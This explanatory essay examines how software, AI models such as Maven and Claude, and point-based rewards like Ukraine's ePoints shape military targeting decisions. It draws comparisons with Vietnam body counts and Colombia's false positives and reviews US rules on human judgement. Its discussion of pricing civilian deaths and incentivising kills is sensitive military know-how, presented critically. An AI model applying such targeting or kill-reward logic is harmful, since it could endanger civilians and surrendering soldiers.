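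Software can also produce the values. In the air-defence process that Pytlak and colleagues describe, a program first estimates how likely each approaching object is to hit a protected site, using its type, distance and path. Another step then selects the most dangerous objects, and the assignment begins after that. People have chosen the model that produces the values but may never see the value for a particular target. There may be no alternative when missiles arrive in two minutes, but there is usually more time when the target is fixed, such as a building.

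### Civilian harm as a price, a limit or nothing

Mammadov and colleagues write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. But their formula includes only the value of the surviving targets and the cost of the weapons. The standard formula also leaves out civilians. The omission may matter little when interceptors hit missiles over the sea, but software that used such a formula to plan attacks on a city would not take into account the people living next to each target.

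A programmer can account for civilian harm by subtracting a penalty for each expected death from the value of the plan, or by forbidding any strike that exceeds a limit on that harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A would kill one civilian at target 1 and three at target 2, while B would kill none at target 1 and one at target 2. Four of the possible plans then compare as follows.

| Plan | Target value destroyed | Expected civilian deaths | Score at a price of 1 per death |
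|---|---|---|---|
| A at target 2, B at target 1 | 11.2 | 3 | 8.2 |
| Both at target 1 | 9.4 | 1 | 8.4 |
| A at target 1, B at target 2 | 9.2 | 2 | 7.2 |
| B at target 1, A held back | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |

Software that ignores civilians chooses the plan that kills three of them, and so does software that deducts less than 0.9 points of target value for each civilian death. If the deduction is between 0.9 and 2.4 points, the software sends both weapons at target 1, and above 2.4 it holds weapon A back. Somebody therefore has to decide how many points a civilian's life is worth, and most commanders would probably be reluctant to write that number down.

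A limit on deaths per strike avoids the need to assign a weight to each death, but deaths within the limit then don't count against a plan. If the limit is three, the software again chooses the plan that kills three people, and would do so even if the extra target value were tiny. A limit of two rules that plan out. A fixed limit also leaves out the comparison with military advantage that proportionality requires, so it could allow a strike whose three deaths are excessive for a target such as a half-empty store of truck tyres.

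Israel reportedly set limits of this kind in Gaza. Two of the intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender had marked. They said the army had several times approved killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on October 7, 2023, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. According to the newspaper, an order the next day limited the total put at risk to 500 civilians a day, but commanders dropped this limit two days later.

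A limit on deaths per strike does little to restrict total deaths when there are many strikes and no daily cap. Israel averaged 429 targets a day in the first five weeks. At that rate, a limit of 20 deaths per strike would permit more than 8,000 deaths a day, far more than actually occurred.

The army told The Guardian that its procedures require it to assess military advantage and expected harm for each target individually, and that it does not make these assessments by category. It also said it doesn't carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive. Both accounts could be partly true, because a limit on expected harm can be used in two ways. In US doctrine, the limit determines who must approve a strike, and the commander must still judge proportionality when the expected harm is below it. When busy officers stop making that judgement for strikes below the limit, they are treating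 it as permission to strike.

Either method also needs an estimate of who is in the building. One of +972's sources said that Israeli software reduced a building's usual number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If the army believed that half of the residents had gone, the program counted five people in a house that normally held ten. If a family of ten had stayed, or had taken in relatives from elsewhere, a strict limit would not have protected them.

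### What Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped develop the image-recognition software but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project's main product, Maven Smart System, now does much more than analyze video. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

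In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite images. The user selects the box, and Maven lists the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process once took eight or nine separate systems.

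In these demonstrations, the software matches weapons to one target at a time. If Maven works the same way in war, it can make the same mistake as the best-match-first method and use weapon A where B would have been enough. The system can show where civilians are, but CSIS does not list civilian harm among the criteria for comparing weapons. The user has to notice the civilians and decide how much they count.

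Much of the planning of US air attacks still takes place outside such software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe a daily air-planning process that needs 72 hours of lead time. They propose AI tools to shorten the process, including tools for the stages when staff choose munitions and allocate aircraft. They found the main obstacle is getting the data, much of which individual units keep in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets.

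The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people using it matched the work of 2,000. It comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose first test of the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in the corps were doing targeting work by 2022 that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS traces the comparison to an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 had matched the performance of the 2003 cell.

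The saving in staff is probably real, since gathering data used to take up most of analysts' time (97% of it, according to Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director). But the claim compares an exercise with a war, and Maven was not the only improvement in military computing and communications in those two decades. The assessment says that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which may include people who supported it from elsewhere. If so, a fair comparison would also count everyone who supplies Maven's data and maintains its models. Matching the 2003 cell's speed and output also doesn't show that the targets were right.

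Maven has since spread throughout the US military. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

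The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't name the earlier campaign it used for comparison. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. It lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, but doesn't say what the other 8,000 or so were. A US missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day, though it is unclear whether AI played any part.

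Maven has included Claude, a large language model made by the US company Anthropic, since late 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran even though President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). Kane and Chaudhry (2026) also write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven in the war.

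Accounts of what Claude did there conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance. But according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Claude does not recommend targets directly. It is an interface that helps users work with Maven's other programs, many of which are older than any large language model.

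The claim that Claude suggested 1,000 targets is the weakest of these. US forces struck that many targets with Maven's help, and Maven has many parts. Intelligence staff also keep databases of thousands of possible targets, and they had begun compiling the Iranian entries years before the war. The number of strikes therefore doesn't show how many targets a language model proposed. The other two accounts differ less than they seem to. If an officer asks Claude which radar stations to attack first and gets an ordered list, Claude has helped rank the targets, even if every fact in the answer came from another program.

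### When a chatbot does the ranking

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported a defence official's account of how the US military might use chatbots to rank targets. Staff could give a language model a list of possible targets and ask which to strike first, given factors such as where aircraft currently are. People would then check the answer.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes a German simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, rather than a formula, assigned ten interceptors to ten threats heading for three protected sites. The model received distances, speeds, threat levels and the priority of each site, and returned a list of numbers within one or two seconds. The interceptors stopped all ten threats, and conventional algorithms did about as well.

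This is thin evidence that a language model can do the job. The researchers tested one scenario, with threats that flew straight. In the procedure they describe, a conventional algorithm makes the first assignment, and the researchers prompt the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better, so a model that changed nothing might have done just as well. However, GPT-4o mini was a small model from 2024, and current models are far more capable.

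Autenrieb and Ostermann see it as an advantage that a language model doesn't need weights for distance, speed and priority set in advance. They call such weights brittle, because a setting that suits one attack may not suit the next. But the weights also record a decision, so an officer can see in the formula that target 2 counts for 6 and target 1 for 10, object to the 6 and calculate what a 3 would change. A language model also trades one consideration against another, but it gives no number to inspect, and rewording the request may change the order. It can explain its ranking, but the explanation may not describe how it produced the list.

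The model's ranking is therefore harder to check than the formula's. To find out whether the third target should have been ninth, a reviewer would have to do the ranking themselves, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

### Ukraine's Delta and GIS Arta

Ukraine has split these tasks between separate programs. One of them, Delta, is mainly a shared map. It combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people, so a unit can see what others have found. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka began Delta, and the defence ministry took it over and has since added tools for coordinating drone missions and passing targets between units.

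The artillery software GIS Arta is closer to the assignment problem of matching weapons to targets. Ukrainian programmers led by Yaroslav Sherstyuk began developing it after Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014. It takes a target's position from a drone or an observer and proposes which guns should fire, based on their location and range. Journalists have compared it to Uber, which finds a nearby car for each passenger. The Times reported in 2022 that GIS Arta had cut the time between sighting a target and firing from 20 minutes to about one.

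GIS Arta and Delta fail in different ways. If GIS Arta chooses badly, the wrong battery fires, and it may waste shells or fire too late. If somebody marks a farm on Delta as a command post, every unit that uses the map may see it as one, and GIS Arta could then find the best gun to destroy it. Maven does both jobs in one program, so a user can go from a mistaken yellow box to a strike without anyone copying the target into another system, which would have given them a chance to notice the mistake.

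Units that use a shared map also do some of the ranking themselves. A drone crew that sees five vehicles on its screen may be able to choose which to attack first, and the points Ukraine awards for kills give the crew a reason to prefer some vehicles over others.

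## Can rewards and prices decide who is attacked?

In August 2024, Ukraine's government started the Army of Drones Bonus programme, better known as ePoints, a competition that awards points for kills. Soldiers still pick their targets, and their commanders can still order them to attack something else. But the point values also rank the targets, and Ukraine's cabinet agrees on those values far from the crew and the officer who approves its strikes.

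### From a strike to a delivery of drones

When a crew flies an exploding drone into a Russian tank, the drone's camera cuts out on impact, so the unit needs other footage to show the result. The unit must submit at least two videos to support each claim, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. It uploads them to Delta, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, check the hit. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025) reports that reviewers award points based on time stamps and verified destruction.

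The points go into the unit's account. The unit then chooses from more than 800 products on Brave1 Market, an online shop, and orders from the manufacturer. The state pays and arranges delivery, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Delivery takes about ten days on average. Operators also regularly receive cash for equipment they destroy, said a battalion commander quoted in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026).

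Barker gives these values for October 2025.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Capturing a soldier with the help of a drone | 120 |
| Destroying a multiple rocket launcher | up to 70 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 |
| Damaging a tank | 20 |
| Killing a drone pilot | 25 |
| Wounding a drone pilot | 15 |
| Killing an infantryman | 12 |
| Wounding an infantryman | 8 |

The government has changed the points it awards as Russian tactics have changed. Killing an infantryman earned two points at first and six from October 2024. As Russia pulled its vehicles back and sent men forward alone or in groups of two or three, the government doubled the reward to 12. Barker dates that increase to May 2025, but Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, dates it to September.

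In March 2026 the ministry added snipers, mobile air-defence crews and army aviation to the scheme, and offered extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems. In April it announced that killing a drone operator would earn twice as many points as killing an infantryman. It also removed the limit on how far from the front a unit could earn points for spotting drone crews, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*. The April announcement may have changed little, because the October 2025 tariff already awarded 25 points for an operator and 12 for an infantryman. Outsiders can't check, because the government now keeps the full list secret. On December 4, 2026, the ministry announced that short-range air-defence units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven one.

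Laichter reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year, and that more than 400 units received about 500,000 items. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the marketplace had delivered more than 774,000 items by November 2026. That month, the defence ministry said its drones had hit more than 2 million Russian targets since the start of the year and killed or seriously injured more than 320,000 soldiers.

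In Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), the head of Ukraine's National Guard values the Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 a point. At that rate, the 12 points awarded for killing an infantryman buy about $1,400 of equipment.

### How a new price changes a crew's choice

In an invented example, a crew has ten drones to use in one night. It can wait beside a road, with an even chance of destroying a tank, or search a line of trees, where it expects to kill three infantrymen.

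| Points per infantryman | Searching the trees | Waiting for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 12 | 36 | 20 |

At six points, a crew that wants the highest score waits for the tank. At 12, it searches the trees, although nobody has ordered it to and the tank is as dangerous as before. The crew's choice changes at about 6.7 points, just as the assignment software's plan changed when an officer typed a lower target value. The officer who approves the strikes sees only three lawful targets.

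Unlike software, which follows the values it is given exactly, crews may care about other things. In The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025), Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, said that crews sometimes have orders to destroy low-scoring targets because a battle requires it. Another commander, Andriy Poltoratskyi, said that the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. Commanders of successful units have an obvious reason to deny that their soldiers chase points, but they also have a strong reason to prevent it, since a unit that ignores an attack may not survive.

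Some evidence suggests that units respond to the points. Soldiers told Barker that some infantry units without full drone teams had created them to earn points. One drone commander described arguments in group chats over which unit had hit a vehicle first. A pilot said that when a Russian vehicle came out of a forest, there was "basically a line of drones waiting to strike it". A central planner would have sent some of those drones elsewhere.

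Focusing on one kind of target can also relieve pressure on another. In June 2025 a Russian blogger wrote that Ukrainian crews had started hunting drone operators and that the pressure on Russian supply lines had eased, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia’s drone nests* (2025). This is one man's impression, and he attributed the change to a new Ukrainian commander, Robert Brovdi, rather than to points. It does show that moving drones from one target to another has a drawback that doesn't appear in videos of successful strikes.

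### Did the points raise Russian casualties?

Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped devise the programme and is now defence minister, said in 2025 that raising the reward for infantry from two points to six had doubled the number killed within a month, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of *Politico*'s reporting. Ukrainian officials told The Guardian that drone units in the competition killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, partly because the reward had risen from six points to 12.

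Several other things changed in the same period. The Guardian reports that 400 units were taking part in the autumn of 2025, up from 95 in August. More units submitting videos would raise the recorded total even if each unit killed no more people than before. Russia was also exposing more infantry, and the Washington Post reports that Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there are fewer leaves to hide under. The supply of drones grew too. *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (h.ua, 2026) reports that the procurement agency contracted 300% more drones in 2026 than in 2025.

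The points may also have changed what units film. Kabachynskyi explains in *Ukraine’s drone strikes hit up to 100,000 Russian troops in late 2025* that if a drone explodes in a dugout with seven soldiers inside and nobody records the bodies, those deaths don't count. A unit that earns 12 points for each filmed casualty has good reason to send a second drone with a camera. Recorded casualties would then rise faster than actual ones.

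Commanders were also giving orders that encouraged crews to attack people. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces set a benchmark that people should make up at least 30% of the targets they attack, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine’s drone strategy leaves Russia losing more troops than it can replace*. Over 11 months they reached 29.59%. If a crew has both an order to attack infantry and a reward for doing so, the casualty total can't show which one led it to attack.

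The later figures are only modest evidence that the tariff had an effect. Drones killed or wounded 35,000 Russian soldiers in December 2025, almost twice the September number. If the reward doubled in September, the timing fits Fedorov's account, but if it doubled in May, the largest increase came months later. *У 2026 році українські дрони уразили понад 300 тисяч російських військових* (Вакаренко, 2026) reports monthly totals between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September 2026, with no upward trend.

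Over roughly the same period, monthly drone hits of all kinds rose from 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. Soldiers made up 28% of the hits in January and about 13% in October, if the last six days of October resembled the first 25. Much of the growth seems to have come from shooting down drones, since the ministry counted about 59,000 drones shot down in August alone. A single price rise could have caused one jump in casualties, and the number of Russians within reach could then have limited any further increase. A better test would compare units just after they joined the scheme with units that had not yet joined, but the ministry's totals don't separate them.

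### What earns points and what doesn't

The best argument for ePoints is that they send drones to units that have shown on video that they can use them, and let those units pick models that work on their part of the front. An army that distributes drones equally will give many to units that waste them, and one that distributes them by request will favour whoever writes the best requests. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that Brave1 also studies high-scoring units for methods worth copying. Ordinary supply continues alongside the market, so a unit with no points still receives drones.

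Units also earn points for work that kills nobody, including reconnaissance, evacuating the wounded and carrying supplies with ground robots instead of soldiers. Taking a prisoner earns a unit ten times as many points as killing an infantryman, because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange for its own.

But the scheme also has a feedback effect, which Fedorov described to The Guardian as "kind of a self-reinforcing cycle". In June 2025 a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points. Fedorenko told Barker that Ukraine needs at least two attack drones for every Russian infantryman, so a kill costs at least 2.6 points and earns 12. That leaves at most 9.4 points, enough for seven more drones. The original reward of two points would not have covered the cost of the drones used. A unit in a busy sector can therefore grow quickly, while an equally skilled unit guarding a quiet stretch of river earns little,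 even if the river is important.

The tariff also gives no points for some useful targets. One pilot told Barker that another team hit an armoured vehicle before his own could, so his team burned the log raft that the vehicle was towing to cross a river. They did this even though the raft earned no points, but only after the vehicle, which did, was gone.

The October 2025 values contained a more serious flaw. Wounding an infantryman earned eight points and killing him earned 12, so killing a man already wounded was worth four more points, enough to buy three basic drones. The law of war protects a wounded soldier who can no longer fight and does not try to. Later accounts suggest that the government has removed the difference. Petrov reports 12 points for a casualty, whether dead or wounded, and The Washington Post describes a single reward for killing or gravely wounding a soldier.

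Problems with surrender are harder to fix by changing prices. In April 2026 the Spartan Brigade, an assault unit of Ukraine's National Guard, submitted two videos to the competition. In the first, a Russian soldier notices an attack drone when it has almost reached him, raises his hands and starts to run, and the video cuts out. In the second, he lies motionless in a field. The Washington Post saw the videos but could not independently verify them. The law forbids attacking a soldier who clearly shows that he intends to surrender and does not try to escape. The crew had perhaps a second to decide whether a man running with his hands raised was surrendering or only terrified.

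In theory, the points gave the crew a reason to spare him. If a capture earns 120 points and a kill 12, trying for a capture is worth more whenever it has a better than one in ten chance of success, leaving aside the time it takes. But an attack drone can't take a prisoner. Somebody has to guide him to Ukrainian lines, perhaps for hours, while other units' drones may still attack him. A crew with only an attack drone in the air can expect 12 points for killing him now and probably nothing later if it spares him. The government could refuse points for any video in which a soldier raises his hands, and the same specialists could check for this. That would at least remove the reward for the killing, though crews might learn to submit a different video.

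The competition also affects software. Units can earn points for hits with drones that use AI to guide themselves in the last moments of flight. Averre reports that Delta has also supplied most of the roughly five million labelled battlefield images that Ukraine uses to train target-recognition programs. Crews have more reason to film whatever earns points, so the points system probably influences which targets future programs learn to recognise.

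### The economics of paying for what can be counted

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in a 1991 paper on employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. They assume that employees do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, because they find it worthwhile or don't mind it. If the employer rewards the measured work, employees do more of it, and they do less of the other work if the two compete for the same time and attention. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out.

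When employees don't mind risk, the best reward for a unit of counted work is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of counted work, and B₂ is the value of an extra unit of uncounted work. The fraction is the amount of uncounted work the employee drops for each extra unit of counted work, and it comes from the employee's costs of effort. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the fraction is a half, the best reward is 6. If B₂ is 20 instead, the best reward is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed wage even though counting is easy. If B₂ is above 20, the best reward is negative, so the employer would do better to discourage the counted work.

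A reward for kills leaves out other parts of a soldier's work, such as checking who someone is and sparing him if he surrenders. Along much of the Ukrainian front, identifying the enemy is comparatively easy because few civilians remain where drones hunt and tanks are easy to recognise. A reward for hits therefore draws less effort away from identification. In a guerrilla war, telling fighters from farmers is the hardest and most valuable part of the job, so under the formula the reward for kills should be small or zero.

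### Body counts in Vietnam

The United States fought such a war in South Vietnam with a strategy of attrition. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there until 1968, wanted to reach a "crossover point" at which his troops killed enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Ukrainian officials reason similarly when they set a goal of 50,000 Russian casualties a month, more than Russia can recruit. Vietnam had no moving front line to show who was winning, so headquarters measured progress by counting bodies. Officers with high counts improved their chances of promotion, and some units gave successful soldiers extra leave.

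Usually, nobody outside the unit saw the bodies. Officers could add to the count, estimate how many people an air strike had killed, or record dead villagers as guerrillas. In a survey of US Army generals that Douglas Kinnard published in 1977, 61% said the counts were often inflated.

As well as inflating reports, the pressure probably got people killed. From December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta during Operation Speedy Express. It recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 people it said it had killed. Guerrillas sometimes carried away the weapons of their dead, but the gap also suggests that many of the dead were unarmed. The Army's inspector general later estimated in an internal report that the operation might have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

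The body count was only one of the causes. The division also used artillery and helicopters heavily in a densely populated area, often at night. But its commander, Julian Ewell, pressed his officers hard for kills, and the count gave them no reason to ask whether a man running from a helicopter was a fighter.

Ukraine's video rule would have prevented some of this, because officers could not have filmed deaths they had invented. It would have done less to protect the villagers, because a video can show that a man is dead without showing who he was.

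### Colombia's "false positives"

Colombian soldiers went further and killed people to have bodies to report. President Álvaro Uribe took office in 2002 promising to defeat the country's guerrillas, and his government pressed the army for results. Soldiers could earn leave, medals and promotion for kills. A secret 2005 defence ministry directive also set cash rewards for capturing or killing members of armed groups, from leaders down to ordinary fighters.

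Some soldiers found civilians easier to kill than guerrillas. They or their accomplices lured poor young men with promises of work, shot them, dressed some of them in uniforms and placed weapons beside them. Colombians call the victims *falsos positivos* (false positives), although in most of these cases the killers had not mistaken them for guerrillas.

The scandal broke in 2008. Young men had gone missing from Soacha, a poor town beside Bogotá, and investigators identified their bodies hundreds of kilometres away. One of them, Fair Leonardo Porras, was 26 and had a learning disability. The army presented him as a guerrilla killed in combat, with a pistol in his right hand, although he was left-handed.

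In *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Leopoldo Fergusson, James Robinson, Dario Romero and Juan Vargas tested the role of incentives by comparing changes across municipalities over time. Comparing only the years before and after 2002 would not have been enough, because the war intensified and more fighting might have produced more killings of every kind. Colonels need results to become generals, who have less left to gain, so if career rewards were driving the murders, they should have increased more where colonels commanded a larger share of the local brigades. They should also have increased more where courts were weak and soldiers had less to fear.

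Acemoglu and his co-authors found both patterns. They also found that where colonels commanded more of the brigades, local courts became worse over the same period and security did not noticeably improve. But the army may have sent colonels to places that differed in other ways, and the data include only reported killings. Because every municipality experienced the national campaign, the comparison can't show how many people would have lived without it. The comparison is still much stronger evidence than a national total that rises after a new reward, which is roughly what Ukraine has published.

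The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court that Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement, announced in 2021 that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 people in this way between 2002 and 2008. The public prosecutor's office had previously counted 2,248 victims over a much longer period.

Changing the ranking did not immediately stop the murders. In November 2007 the head of the armed forces ordered units to value demobilisations and captures above kills, much as Ukraine now rewards captures more than kills. Soldiers still killed the men from Soacha in 2008. Reported cases fell steeply only after the scandal became public and the government dismissed 27 officers and soldiers, which suggests that the risk of punishment mattered at least as much as the official ranking.

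Ukraine differs from Colombia in ways that make a repetition unlikely. Brave1, which checks the claims, is separate from the brigades that make them. The videos show the attack as well as the body, and a crew would struggle to stage an attack on a kidnapped civilian in the middle of a battlefield. These protections depend on where the fighting takes place. If Ukraine applied the same tariff to saboteurs without uniforms in a city, a video of a man falling in the street would prove very little.

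### Bounties and assassination markets

Ukraine and Colombia offered rewards to soldiers who already had orders to fight. A bounty extends the offer to outsiders. In 2003 the United States paid $30 million to an informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's sons Uday and Qusay were hiding, and American troops killed both in the battle that followed. The reward was for information, but it helped bring about their deaths. Evidence for other bounties is weaker. In 2020 The New York Times reported that US intelligence believed Russia had offered Afghan militants money to kill American and allied soldiers. The next year, the White House said the intelligence agencies had only low to moderate confidence in that assessment, and nobody has publicly tied a particular death to the money.

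Jim Bell, an American engineer, took the idea to its extreme in *Assassination Politics*, an essay he began circulating online in 1995. He imagined people anonymously contributing digital money to a prize for whoever correctly predicted the date of a named person's death. The person best placed to predict it would be the killer. No contributor would have ordered a murder or need to know who committed it. Who was in danger would depend on the size of the prize, and no one would approve the killing.

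People have since built crude versions. A website called Assassination Market appeared in 2013 and collected bitcoin pledges for the killing of officials, including Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. In 2018 users of Augur, a betting platform without a central operator, created bets on whether Donald Trump and other public figures would die by a certain date. There is no public evidence that either led to a killing. The sums were small, and a killer would have had to trust anonymous strangers to pay.

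Life insurance is also only a contract that pays when somebody dies, and it has led people to kill. In 2008 a Los Angeles jury convicted two women, Helen Golay and Olga Rutterschmidt, of murdering two homeless men whose lives they had insured. Legislators had recognised the danger by 1774, when Britain's Life Assurance Act banned people from insuring lives in which they had no interest. Courts also generally refuse to let a murderer collect.

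Regulators treat betting on deaths similarly. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market in predictions about the Middle East after two senators warned that traders could profit from assassinations. In 2010 Congress gave the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission power to block contracts on assassination, terrorism or war, and in 2011 the commission adopted a rule that bars the exchanges it regulates from listing them. Such a rule has little effect on a platform that has no operator to fine.

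The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare interprets the Hague Regulations of 1907 as prohibiting "putting a price upon an enemy's head" and offering rewards for an enemy "dead or alive". Lawyers usually understand this as an offer to anyone who will kill a particular person. Ukraine's points system names nobody and rewards only its own forces, with equipment, for attacks on soldiers they may already lawfully kill. It probably falls outside the rule, though offering 12 points for killing a soldier and 120 for capturing one alive comes close to the phrase "dead or alive".

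## What does the person who approves a strike actually do?

Military leaders promise that a person makes every final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote during the war with Iran that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. He then wrote that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

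Retired commanders take a similar view in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, accepts AI that supports the kill chain but not AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. That is a good reason to use software to read intelligence, but it doesn't show how long an approver looks at each target, what they see or how often they refuse.

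### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Its best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon can meet this requirement even if its operator never exercises that judgement. In a separate paragraph, the directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and obey the law of war.

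Some requirements are more concrete. A weapon's controls must show operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform, and give them a clear way to switch functions off. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or prompt the operator for more input. Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before full development and again before troops receive it.

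Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

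### What the directive leaves out

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what an appropriate level of judgement is or who decides. The United States had already defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper for the CCW, the UN convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons, arguing that no single level suits every situation. That argument is reasonable, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a commander planning to bomb a workshop may have days. But such a flexible standard is hard to enforce, because an officer who glanced at a target for 20 seconds can always argue that this was appropriate in the circumstances.

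The directive also does not require anyone to approve each target. A person can exercise the required judgement by assessing the area and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers. The Service's *Defense Primer* states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Cooper's promise therefore goes further than the directive, and a later commander could drop it without violating the directive.

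The largest gap concerns software that recommends targets. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it applies to the bomb that hits a building but probably not to the program that recommended the building, because the program doesn't fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the software that selects targets as part of a weapon system in its own right. That could extend testing and senior review to how targets are chosen, though the Pentagon would have to decide which software to include, since almost any intelligence database can contribute to a strike.

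The Pentagon also has general principles for AI, under which staff should understand the technology they use. But officials admit that projects don't always follow the department's guidelines closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), an article on a congressional watchdog's review. The projects the watchdog surveyed included weapons with target recognition.

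### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "human judgment", and its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The Pentagon may still keep the phrase in the directive, but the President didn't tell it to.

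A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline or finished a revision without publishing it.

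Congress is considering a bill with its own wording on human judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the provisions, which a Senate committee approved in 2026. The bill would restrict the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't describe what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would extend the standard to planning, where people and software settle much of what happens in a strike.

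### Britain's plans for faster targeting

The British government also says it wants to make and carry out targeting decisions faster. In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, it promised a Digital Targeting Web by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion. This network would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. If a ship detected a target, for example, a commander elsewhere could choose between an aircraft, a drone and a cyberattack.

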